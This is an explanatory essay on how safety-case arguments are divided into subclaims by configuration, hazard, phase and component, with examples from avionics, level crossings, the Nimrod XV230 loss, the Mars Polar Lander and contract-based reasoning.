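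The main problem with splitting a claim by configuration is the number of configurations. In integrated modular avionics, many of an aircraft's functions share a set of computers, and engineers can move functions from one computer to another. Ten functions and five computers allow 5¹⁰ possible assignments, or nearly ten million, which is too many to write a subclaim for each. The traditional alternative is a safety case for one fixed configuration, but Bate and Kelly object that this nullifies the system's flexibility, because every other configuration needs a new case. Engineers can instead group similar configurations, but some real ones may then belong to no group, such as a level crossing where a maintenance crew has temporarily disconnected a barrier.

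*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) also uses the hazard split, as in the control system with hazards H1, H2 and H3. A case that follows the template lists the critical ways in which an AI system could create cyber risk, with a side-claim that the list is comprehensive. Apart from hazards that nobody thought of, the usual gap is combinations of hazards. At the crossing, a failed warning light or a slow barrier may be tolerable while the other safeguard works, but if both happen at once, a driver may have no warning at all. Ten hazards make 45 pairs, so authors need a way to decide which combinations to examine.

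### Dividing time

One of Rushby's phase splits has two subclaims: a property is true when the system starts, and it remains true thereafter. The standard way to establish the claim about "thereafter" is mathematical induction. (Despite its name, mathematical induction is deductive, and has nothing to do with the inductive steps that Rushby objects to.) Write I(s) to mean that the property holds when the system is in state s, and let s₀ be the state in which it starts. The engineers show that

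I(s₀), and

I(s) → I(s′) for every step from a state s to a next state s′.

If a property holds at the start and each step preserves it, then it holds for as long as the system runs. Bloomfield and Bishop call this split "infinite set" because these two subclaims cover an unlimited number of moments.

Finding a property that every step preserves often takes ingenuity. Suppose an air traffic system must always keep aircraft more than 2 miles apart. Two jets that are 2.1 miles apart and flying straight at each other, each at 480 miles an hour, satisfy this now but will violate it in less than half a second. So being more than 2 miles apart at one step does not guarantee it at the next, even if the system would never let two jets get into that position. The usual solution is to prove something stronger, for instance that the aircraft are more than 2 miles apart *and* there is still time to turn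 them before they get that close. If this is true at the start and every step preserves it, it is always true, and the original property follows.

The steps must always preserve the property. If a controller takes ten steps a second and each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of breaking the property, the chance that the property still holds after a million steps, or about 28 hours, is only about 37%.

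The side-claim is that the system's state can change only through the steps in the proof. A power cut might restart the controller with old data, or a technician might edit a setting by hand, and the proof probably covers neither.

The proof is also about a model, so the author has to connect the model to the real system. *PLACIDUS* (2024) includes a hypothetical case that uses a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviour for violations of a specification. The claim about the system has four subclaims: the model represents the system, the specification correctly expresses the intended property, the checker found no violations, and the checking procedure is sound. Together, these subclaims connect the checker's result to the system, so a reader can follow the reasoning and notice if a step is missing.

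A life-cycle split resembles an induction, but it doesn't ensure that each phase begins where the last one ended. For a nuclear reactor, Rushby suggests one subclaim about the safety of the reactor in operation and another about the safety of its disposal plan, and an author might add one about design. After a reactor shuts down for good, its fuel still needs cooling, while the operating staff are leaving and the demolition crews are arriving. If the argument about operation stops at shutdown, and the disposal plan starts with a cold, empty reactor, the case omits a dangerous period. One way to prevent such gaps, borrowed from induction, is to specify in each phase's subclaim the condition in which that phase leaves the system, and check that the next phase starts from that condition.

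A life-cycle split can also leave out later changes, because an argument about operation is usually about the system as designed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) gave change its own branch in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems. The main subclaims of that branch are that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

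Bloomfield and Bishop's list also includes a "monotonic" argument, in which the new system only improves on the old one. For example, if an old level crossing was safe, and the new one is at least as good in every respect that matters, the new one is safe too. However, few changes are purely improvements. Faster barriers make a car less likely to cross in front of a train, but they also give a slow lorry less time to get clear.

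### Nesting and order

Real cases put one split inside another. An author might split a claim by hazard, then split each hazard by the functions whose failure could cause it, and then look at failures of individual components. *A Pattern to Argue the Compliance of System Safety Requirements Decomposition* (de Oliveira, Braga and colleagues, 2014) presents a reusable argument with roughly this shape and applies it to a car's braking system. One of the hazards is losing the brakes on all four wheels, and its failure condition is that brake units 1 to 4 all fail to brake.

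For some pairs of splits, the order makes no logical difference. "In every mode, every hazard is under control" means the same as "every hazard is under control in every mode". With four modes and three hazards, either order gives the same twelve subclaims. This assumes both lists are fixed in advance. An author who starts with modes may draw up a separate list of hazards for each one, and miss a hazard that develops in one mode and does its damage in another, such as ice that forms on the wings of a parked aeroplane.

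The order matters more when one of the splits is over components. Suppose the author of the braking case starts with the four brake units and considers whether the failure of each one could leave the car with no brakes. It could not, because the other three would still work. All four subclaims are true, but the case doesn't cover all four units failing together, which could happen if they share a power supply. An author who starts with the hazard has to include this combined failure from the start. The pattern by de Oliveira and colleagues also has optional subclaims that the functions and components involved are independent, which would prompt someone to ask about the power supply.

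Starting with hazards has a drawback too, because separate branches can rely on conflicting assumptions about the same component. When its power fails, a valve in a chemical plant might need to open to prevent an explosion but close to prevent a toxic leak. If different people write the two branches, one may assume that the valve fails open and the other that it fails closed. One of them must be wrong, but a reviewer who reads one branch at a time might find both convincing. An author who started with components would have had to list both requirements for the valve together.

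Neither order helps much with a property that cuts across all the branches. Seater (2009), in *Building Dependability Arguments for Software Intensive Systems*, developed a method for arguing about properties that cut across the normal division into functions, with case studies from a proton therapy centre and a cryptographic voting system. Ballot secrecy is one such property. Suppose a voting system records voters' names as they arrive, stores votes in the order they are cast, and counts them at the end. None of these functions on its own reveals how anyone voted. But if everyone votes in order of arrival, anyone who compares the list of names with the list of votes can work out how each person voted. An argument that splits first by function could include "this function does not reveal anyone's vote" in every branch, and each of those subclaims would be true even though the system as a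 whole does not keep votes secret.

An author can avoid this by splitting first over assets, the things that need protection, and then over functions. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes a method called CASCADE that starts with assets. The author identifies them, considers whether each one affects a single component or a larger span of the product, and only later connects claims about possible attacks to evidence. In the voting system, the link between a voter and a vote would be an asset, and the author would have to consider both lists together when arguing about it.

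## Incomplete lists of hazards and other members

Every way of splitting a claim depends on a list, and one missing item can mean that the subclaims don't establish the whole claim. A list of hazards is usually the hardest to complete. A system's components appear on its drawings and its modes appear in its software, but there is no record of the ways it could hurt someone until a team thinks of them.

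### What the control-system example leaves out

In the GSN diagram that Rushby's example is based on, the claim above H1, H2 and H3 is only that all *identified* hazards are under control. An oval at the side contains the unsupported assumption "All hazards have been identified". Rushby turns this assumption into a side-claim, with the hazard analysis as its evidence.

Rushby also points out that the step relies on an unstated assumption that the hazards are independent. The limits are one in a million per year for H2 and one in a thousand for H3, so if the two are independent, the chance of both in the same year is below one in a billion. If they aren't, we know only that both happen no more often than H2 alone, so the limit is one in a million, a thousand times higher. The team also judged how severe each hazard would be on its own, but the two together might do far more harm than either.

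The diagram has an odd second branch, about software integrity levels (SILs). These are grades of rigour for software development, and SIL 4 is the most demanding. The branch contains the claim that the developers built the primary protection system to SIL 4 and the secondary one to SIL 2, and it refers to a separate list of "identified software hazards". If these hazards are not among H1, H2 and H3, the side-claim that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards is false. If they are, the first branch already covers them, and it is unclear what the second branch adds.

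To connect the two branches, Rushby guesses that H2 and H3 involve subsystems that contain software. The estimates for H2 and H3 would then depend on how often the software fails, and the safety integrity levels (SILs) are a reason to believe the assumed failure rates. Rushby therefore moves the SIL claims down beside the evidence for H2 and H3, which leaves a single list of hazards at the top.

### Counting combinations

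A list of n hazards has 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more, of which n(n − 1)/2 are pairs. Ten hazards have 1,013 combinations, and only 45 of them are pairs. Twenty hazards have more than a million combinations, including 190 pairs, so nobody can write a subclaim for each combination.

Engineers usually avoid this by starting from the harm and working backwards. In fault tree analysis (FTA), which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, the analyst picks an unwanted event and asks what could cause it, alone or in combination. The analyst then asks the same about each cause until the answers are basic events, such as a broken lamp. Finally, the analyst extracts the "minimal cut sets", the smallest sets of basic events that bring about the unwanted one. At the level crossing, the unwanted event might be that a driver gets no warning of a train. A failed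 detector would be one cut set, and failed lights together with a stuck barrier would be another. The analyst doesn't have to consider most of the other combinations, because they don't lead to the event.

A fault tree starts from an event that somebody has already named. In the control-system example, fault trees support the figures for H2 and H3, but they provide no evidence that H4 does not exist.

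Analysts can also miss a combination because the two things involved are connected only by being close together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* therefore recommends examining how systems affect each other once they are installed on the same platform. A system that looks low-risk in isolation may create a new hazard when it is next to another system.

### Everything else

A catch-all item can complete a list of hazards, as it can a list of modes. But the subclaim that any other hazard is absent or sufficiently rare is often the hardest in the case to support. The team can try to prove that the design rules out H1, and can draw fault trees for H2 and H3, but it has no event to put at the top of a fault tree for "any other hazard".

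Sometimes the design makes this last item easy to argue. A program that rejects every message it does not recognise treats all unexpected messages alike, so one argument covers them. A level crossing that lowers its barriers whenever it detects a fault is similar, but it can't respond to faults it doesn't detect.

An operating record is one kind of evidence that can cover hazards nobody has identified. Suppose accidents happen at random at a constant rate of r per year. The chance of none in T years is then e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So after T years without an accident, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T per year. For one system, thirty years without an accident show only that the rate is below about one accident per ten years. Showing that it is below one per million years would take about three million years without an accident,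 or three thousand years with a thousand identical systems. The record also stops being relevant if somebody modifies the system or starts using it differently.

### Methods for finding hazards

In practice, authors argue that a list is complete by describing how the team made it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The analysts set the scope, list the ways each part or step can fail, and work out the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number" and act on the failures above some cut-off, as *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* describes. Multiplying can hide differences in severity, since on ten-point scales a rare catastrophe (2 × 10 × 5) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (10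 × 2 × 5).

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team takes each part of a process in turn and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early", "late" and "other than" to its intended behaviour. For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. At the crossing, the intention might be that the detector sends a signal when a train approaches. "No" suggests a dead detector, "late" suggests a train travelling faster than the designers expected, and "other than" suggests that something besides a train sets off the detector.

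Nancy Leveson, who developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), regards safety as a property of the whole system and treats accidents as failures of control that can occur even when every part works. In STPA, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the command "raise the barriers" is unsafe if a second train is coming. An FMEA of the crossing might well miss this, because no part has failed.

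All these methods give the team a grid to fill in. A HAZOP that applies 8 guide words to 20 points in a process has 160 questions, and a reviewer can check that the team answered every one. But the grid comes from a description of the system, so it has no row for a hazard that involves something missing from the description. A completed grid therefore doesn't establish the side-claim that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. How strongly it supports that claim depends on how much such teams usually miss.

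### How much teams find

Since nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards, researchers mostly compare teams' lists with each other. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software in a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different technique for each system, so that every technique was applied to every system once. The students wrote down software safety requirements, roughly the things the software must do to prevent a hazard.

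| Technique | Mean share of all requirements reported | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did best on both measures, though it took longest. Its groups still reported slightly more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups. However, the experiment produced only nine group reports, three for each technique, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. The classification of requirement types also came partly from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured STPA.

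Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", but its denominator is the total that the three groups reported, not the number of real hazards. The three figures add up to 100%, so either no two groups reported the same requirement or the total includes duplicates. In both cases, the experiment ranks the techniques but doesn't show how much all of them missed.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day for a London clinic service in which pharmacists monitor patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A six-hour workshop used a healthcare version of FMEA (HFMEA). A two-hour workshop used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a form of brainstorming with guide words and prompts. Each had five participants, with the same mix of pharmacists, administrators and software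 developers, but no one attended both. The two groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same breakdown of the service's tasks.

The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the HFMEA group found 72. The HFMEA group also found 17 of those 61 and partly found another 11. The overlap was no better for serious risks. The HFMEA group marked 12 risks as both top-rated and worth further analysis, and the SWIFT group partly matched five and fully matched none.

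Potts and colleagues used these overlaps to estimate the total number of risks, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If a second catch of fish includes 37% of the fish tagged in the first, it probably contains about 37% of all the fish in the lake. If a partial match counts as half, the HFMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks. Its own 72 risks should therefore be about 37% of the total, which makes the total about 195. A correction for small samples lowers this to 190. Together the groups found roughly 110 different risks, so on this estimate they missed about 80.

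The estimate is rough. It assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, but two groups will tend to notice the same obvious ones, which makes the total too low. The total can also be too high if groups describe the same risk differently and it is counted twice. Two of the researchers compared the lists separately and at first agreed only moderately about which risks matched.

The hazards that both groups missed are more worrying than the total. Both lists largely omitted communication with other health services, especially family doctors, which earlier incident investigations had identified as a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the service takes blood samples. The HFMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. The task breakdown covered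 only the parts of the service that the service itself controlled, so the grid had no row for problems between organisations. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

Differences in method only partly explain why lists of hazards differ. Potts and colleagues cite a study by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process. The groups mapped the process similarly but had only a few risks in common, and they rated the severity of those differently. The use of a recognised method therefore does not seem to be sufficient evidence that a list is complete. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and comparing the results with records of past incidents. Using several methods does not seem to be the norm, at least in radiotherapy, where 49 of the 62 hazard analyses in the *Systematic review of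 prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used only one.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the causes for the government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

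The fire began in a compartment next to one of the fuel tanks. A duct along the bottom of the compartment carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. Fuel could pool around the duct, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave concludes that the fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added another hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The heat source was therefore about twenty years older than the probable fuel source, and the danger came from having both in one place.

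The Nimrod's safety case was completed the year before the accident. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE Systems split the argument by numbered hazard, but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

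So the duct fire was on the list, but its subclaim had no good evidence behind it. The list may also have been incomplete. Haddon-Cave writes that careful work would have identified the fire risks from both the duct and the refuelling equipment, which suggests that the second was overlooked. Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the case did not address the compartment's lack of a fire suppression system.

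A neat diagram could have hidden all of this. In the same speech, Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York about diagrams in which the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" appears with only a reference to the hazard log, when the real argument is not so simple. The control-system example includes an almost identical claim. An author could have written it above the Nimrod's list, and a reader would have had to check the log to find that 40% of the hazards were still open.

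As at the clinic, other people already had some of the missing information. The RAF confirmed to FlightGlobal that flight tests of another Nimrod version had identified the risk in the mid-1980s, and that nobody had corrected it in XV230's fleet. A hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the case, and few knew it existed.

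Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That operating record was poor evidence of safety, because the aircraft was ageing and had gained refuelling equipment during that time. The assumption also gave people little reason to look for hazards. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson has criticised safety cases in general for encouraging confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

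### What an author can still claim

Haddon-Cave, following Kelly and another York engineer, John McDermid, concludes that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". The logical problem remains, because "all the risks are controlled" needs a complete list just as much, though the change may improve the attitude of the people writing the case. The claim has to be narrower. For the control system, it might be that the developers have eliminated H1 and kept H2 and H3 within their limits, under stated conditions, and that a search by stated methods found no other hazards.

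Limiting the conditions helps if somebody enforces the limits. A crossing that is safe only for trains below a certain speed needs signalling that keeps faster trains away. Limiting the scope of the analysis is riskier, because the hazards outside it remain. The problems between organisations at the clinic went unnoticed in this way. Potts and colleagues suggest that a team record the issues outside its scope and regularly review whether the scope should change.

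Monitoring can make up for some causes missing from the list. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, mention adding a monitor that detects a hazardous condition while the system is running and masks it. At the crossing, a separate device could signal approaching trains to stop whenever the barriers were up. This would guard against unlisted causes, provided that the train had room to stop, but not against unlisted hazards, such as a barrier coming down on a cyclist. To learn of those hazards, the operator has to rely on reports of incidents and near misses, and somebody has to reopen the case when a report arrives.

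The remaining doubt should appear in the case itself. Bloomfield and colleagues attach a "defeater", a specific reason for doubt, to the side-claim of a decomposition to record that the list may have overlooked some cases. Until someone deals with the defeater, their software treats the side-claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree, as unsupported. The case's authors can refute the defeater, change the system or the case, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if they judge it insignificant. If they accept it, the software treats the defeater as false and the case can count as complete.

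Bloomfield and Rushby require authors to know about every residual doubt, examine it and make a conscious decision about it. That is awkward for a list of hazards, because an author can know that the list may be incomplete without knowing anything about the missing hazards, including how bad they would be. A second team working independently would at least give the author some idea of how many are missing. For the warfarin service the number was about 80, and it would be hard to call those risks insignificant without knowing what they were.

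## Properties that do not pass from parts to whole, and contracts as a repair

Showing that every part has a property does not establish that the whole has it unless the property carries over from parts to whole. Freedom from runtime exceptions carries over, but an aeroplane is not necessarily safe because its parts are. Many properties lie in between, and some fail to carry over in ways that are hard to predict.

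### How properties combine

The argument about runtime exceptions requires that no component raise an exception on any input, including inputs it never receives in its current system. A component that divides by a number from its neighbour may run for years without an exception because the neighbour never sends a zero. If an engineer moves that component to another system, it may receive a zero there and raise an exception.

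Response times add up, which is why the three subsystems with a 10-millisecond deadline left 1 millisecond for the mechanism that joins them. Adding the limits works only if each one always holds. If each subsystem meets its limit in 99% of cases, we can safely conclude only that all three do so together in at least 97%. The limits must also hold after the subsystems are joined. A subsystem that takes 3 milliseconds with a processor to itself might take 5 when it shares one.

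Privacy can have a budget too. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined what became known as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. The analyst adds random noise to each answer. For any two databases that differ in one person's record, the probability of any given result from one database is at most e^ε times its probability from the other, so a smaller ε means more privacy. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11. If the analyst publishes ten such results, the factors multiply, and the limit for all ten together is

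(e^0.1)¹⁰ = e^1.0 ≈ 2.72

Ten analyses at 0.1 each therefore add up to at most 1.0, even if the analyst chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. This bound depends on the side-claim that every analysis uses fresh noise. Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes, then the same count excluding Mr Smith, and adds the same random number to both. Either figure alone protects Mr Smith, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and reveals whether he has diabetes.

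Programs deadlock when they wait for each other for ever, and freedom from deadlock does not carry over from parts to whole at all. Suppose two programs each need a printer and a scanner, and one takes the printer first while the other takes the scanner first. Each program always finishes when it runs alone, but if they run together, each may take its first device and then wait for the one the other is holding. Testing either program alone, however thoroughly, would not reveal this. One remedy is a rule that every program takes the printer first. Any program that has the scanner then already has the printer, so neither program waits for ever. The rule governs how the programs share devices, and an author could cite it in a side-claim.

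### Two secure machines that make an insecure one

Information-flow security means, roughly, that people without clearance can't learn anything about secret inputs from the outputs they see. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that connecting two systems that each have this property can produce a system that lacks it. A simplified version of his example follows.

Machine A receives secret messages and also sends some at random. When it stops, a public screen shows whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. The number it sends is equally likely to be odd or even, so the screen is equally likely to show either word whatever arrives, and someone reading it learns nothing about the incoming messages. Machine B works the same way, stops when A does, and has its own screen.

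Now an engineer connects the machines so that each receives every message the other sends. People outside can still send secret messages to A. Let k be the number of messages that pass between the machines, and m the number that reach A from outside. A counts k + m messages and B counts k. If k is 6 and m is 0, both screens show "even". If k is 6 and m is 1, A's screen shows "odd" and B's still shows "even". The screens differ exactly when m is odd, so a passer-by who sees different words on them can conclude, without knowing k, that at least one secret message came in.

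The random number k hides m only as long as nobody publishes anything else about k, and B's screen publishes something else about k. This is the same cancellation as in the two figures about Mr Smith. Neither machine has malfunctioned. If an author split the claim "this network leaks no secrets" into one subclaim about A and one about B, both subclaims would be true but the parent claim would be false.

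McCullough's remedy was a stricter property, restrictiveness, which machines keep when connected. An author could use it as the subclaim for each machine, if the machines have it. In 1994 John McLean published a more general theory of which security properties survive which kinds of connection. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can judge security from one run of a system. One run is enough to tell whether a level crossing's barriers were up when a train passed, but whether the word "odd" reveals anything depends on what else could have led to the same word.

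### Leveson's argument

Leveson, the developer of STPA, holds that safety too is an emergent property, which depends on how components interact. Leveson calls an accident a "system accident" when it arises from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any one of them. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", although engineers have traditionally tried to prevent accidents by making each component more reliable.

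In *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby observes that no single component makes an aeroplane safe, although one can easily make it unsafe.

One of Leveson's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower its bow. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividers, so water entering through the doors ran to one side as the ship turned. A sister ship had once made the same crossing from Dover with its doors open and arrived safely. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the schedule and the crew each made decisions that seemed reasonable on the information they had,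 without knowing how they would combine.

This is persuasive about organisations, but not every part worked, because the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 comes closer. The lander sent no data during its descent, so there is no direct evidence of what happened. But a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had little doubt that the engines shut down too early. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces this to a few lines of software.

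The lander unfolded its three legs about 1,500 metres above the surface. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the jolt of unfolding could make a sensor give a false signal for 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was always long enough to be recorded. At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The false signals had ended by then, so all the sensors looked healthy, but the software did not erase its earlier record. Below 40 metres, a recorded touchdown from a healthy sensor was enough to shut down the engines. The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. For the next lander, engineers fixed this by adding one line of code that resets the record.

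The engines obeyed their command, the sensors behaved as they had in tests, and the software met its own requirements document. However, that document left out a sentence from the system requirements that prohibited using the touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. According to JPL, the system engineers meant this sentence to protect against false signals but did not say so. Someone who traced each system requirement forward into the software requirements, as in the aviation example, would have found the gap, so the accident is partly an example of an incomplete list.

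It is also an example of sensible decisions that combined badly. The software started reading the sensors early because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other projects. A test in June 1997 showed the false signals, and two weeks later a team reviewed the touchdown software without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring mistake had disconnected the sensors. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal in a fault tree, but the contractor's description of the software satisfied them. The fault was discovered only when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed a "touchdown" button too early, released it, and saw the engines shut down anyway.

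Engineers can state the important fact about the sensor in one sentence: it may signal touchdown for up to about 33 milliseconds while the legs unfold. This suggests, in reply to Leveson, that engineers can assure components separately if they also specify how the components interact.

Leveson is not really opposed to this. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of the same book, describes a design process in which engineers divide a system into subsystems and assign each one its share of the safety constraints, so that teams can then build the subsystems independently. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) attribute the safety of air traffic control to its division into sectors and phases of flight, with strict limits on how one controller hands an aircraft to another. The remaining dispute is whether engineers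 can write down every interaction that matters.

### Contracts

A contract states what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. When engineers combine components, they discharge each assumption by checking that something in the system or its surroundings satisfies it.

Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) includes a small example with three components:

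| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Input below 20 | Output below twice its input |
| B | Input below 20 | Output below its input plus 15 |
| C | Nothing | Output equal to the sum of its two inputs |
| Whole system | Input below 10 | Output below 50 |

Suppose that all values are whole numbers, the system's input goes to A, A's output goes to B and C, and B's output goes to C. The system's input is at most 9, which satisfies A's assumption, so A's output is below 18 and therefore at most 17. That satisfies B's assumption, so B's output is below 32 and therefore at most 31. C adds these two outputs, so its result is at most 48, which is below 50. This check doesn't require looking inside any component.

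The same contracts are not enough if the numbers can be fractional. From an input of 9.9, A may produce 19.7 and B may produce 34.6, so C produces 54.3. The system then violates its contract even though every component satisfies its own. Someone writing the argument could easily assume whole numbers without stating that assumption.

Contracts would have exposed the problem with the Mars lander if the right people had written them. The software assumed that two positive readings in a row meant that the lander was on the ground. The sensor could guarantee this only after the legs had finished unfolding. A reviewer comparing the two statements would have seen the mismatch. Likewise, if a mechanic connects an aeroplane's pedals to its rudder the wrong way round, the pedals do not provide the signal that the rudder assumes.

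In a decomposition based on contracts, some subclaims state that a component meets its contract, and others state that an assumption is satisfied. The side-claim is that components affect each other only in the ways their contracts cover. McGeorge and Glomsrud give each of these subclaims its own module. Their example, a system with three components, has four modules about contracts (one for the system itself) and four about assumptions. The system's module states only what the system assumes, not which component provides it. A team that replaces that component can therefore leave the system's module unchanged and reconsider only whether the new component satisfies the assumption.

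Contracts work best when the teams talk to each other. Rushby points out in *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) that people who develop components without knowing about each other would need luck or "unusual prescience" to write assumptions and guarantees that match. One solution is to design a component first and then calculate the weakest assumptions under which it works, so that other teams know the minimum they have to provide.

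### Assumptions that run in a circle

Two components often rely on each other. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, warns that reasoning about such pairs is circular and "potentially unsound". Whether it is sound depends on timing and on what the components guarantee.

Suppose two components copy each other's number, and each has a contract guaranteeing that its own number is 0 if the other's is 0. If they copy instantly, it does not follow that both numbers are 0, because both could be 1 without either component breaking its contract.

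The reasoning does work if each component copies the number that the other had a moment ago. Write p for "A's number is 0" and q for "B's number is 0". The contracts are now:

- A: if q was true at every moment before t, then p is true at t.
- B: if p was true at every moment before t, then q is true at t.

No moments come before the start, so both p and q have to be true then. Suppose that one of them later became false. There would be a first moment at which this happened, and at that moment one of the components would have broken its guarantee even though the other had behaved properly all along. Its contract rules that out, so p and q are always true. This is mathematical induction again, and it works for any guarantee that nothing bad ever happens. (Computer scientists call these "safety properties", which is confusing here, because they need not have anything to do with harm.)

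The argument about a first bad moment doesn't apply to a guarantee that something good eventually happens, because at every moment there is still time for it to happen. Suppose A guarantees that it will eventually send a message if B does, and B guarantees the same if A does. If both wait forever, no message is sent, yet both contracts hold because neither component's assumption ever comes true. To break the circle, one component has to guarantee that it will send its message without waiting for the other. In *Composing Specifications* (1993), Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport proved a general theorem about combining contracts, which requires the assumptions to be of the "nothing bad happens" kind.

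Designers can also avoid the waiting. Rushby recommends that no component let another control its progress. The sender sends its data without waiting for an acknowledgement, and the receiver has to handle old or missing data. Waiting might seem more reliable, but the sender may wait for ever if the receiver has failed.

Information-flow security doesn't fit this scheme, because a leak is not a bad event at one moment in a single run. Contracts about single runs would not have been enough for the two machines with screens.

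### Safety cases in modules

Different people usually write different parts of a large safety case. In Britain, train operators, station operators and the companies that run the track have had to write separate safety cases, and each case depends on things the other companies control. Kelly warns in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that safety is not a "sum of parts" property, and that authors should therefore pay as much attention to the dependencies between modules as to the modules themselves.

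Kelly's solution, in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001), is to treat the modules of a safety case rather like components with contracts. The paper lists seven things that a module should declare. The first three are the module's own objectives, its evidence and the context in which it applies. The fourth is any claim that still needs support from elsewhere. The last three are the objectives, evidence and context in other modules that it relies on. For example, the argument that some software is good enough may depend on a hardware interlock, which is covered by the hardware module.

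When one module supports a claim that another needs, a contract records the match. If a team later rewrites its module, the other module remains valid as long as the new version meets the contract. But the people writing the case also have to check that the modules are consistent. If the software team for a level crossing assumes 20 trains a day and the system team assumes 60, the two arguments do not belong in the same case, even if their claims match.

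Kelly also warns that two modules may both leave out an objective because each team thinks the other is dealing with it. Declaring dependencies can expose this gap. If the train operator and the station operator each declare that they rely on the other to keep passengers away from closing doors, a reviewer can see that neither has accepted the job. Declarations don't expose a problem that neither team has thought of.

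A company that sells a component faces the opposite problem, because it doesn't know what system the component will go into. Some sell buyers a pack of evidence, which Kelly compares to giving a house buyer a pile of building materials. Kelly would prefer a partial safety case. For instance, the seller of an operating system could argue that programs cannot interfere with each other's memory, since almost any buyer will need that claim. The buyer would still have to check that the seller's assumptions hold.

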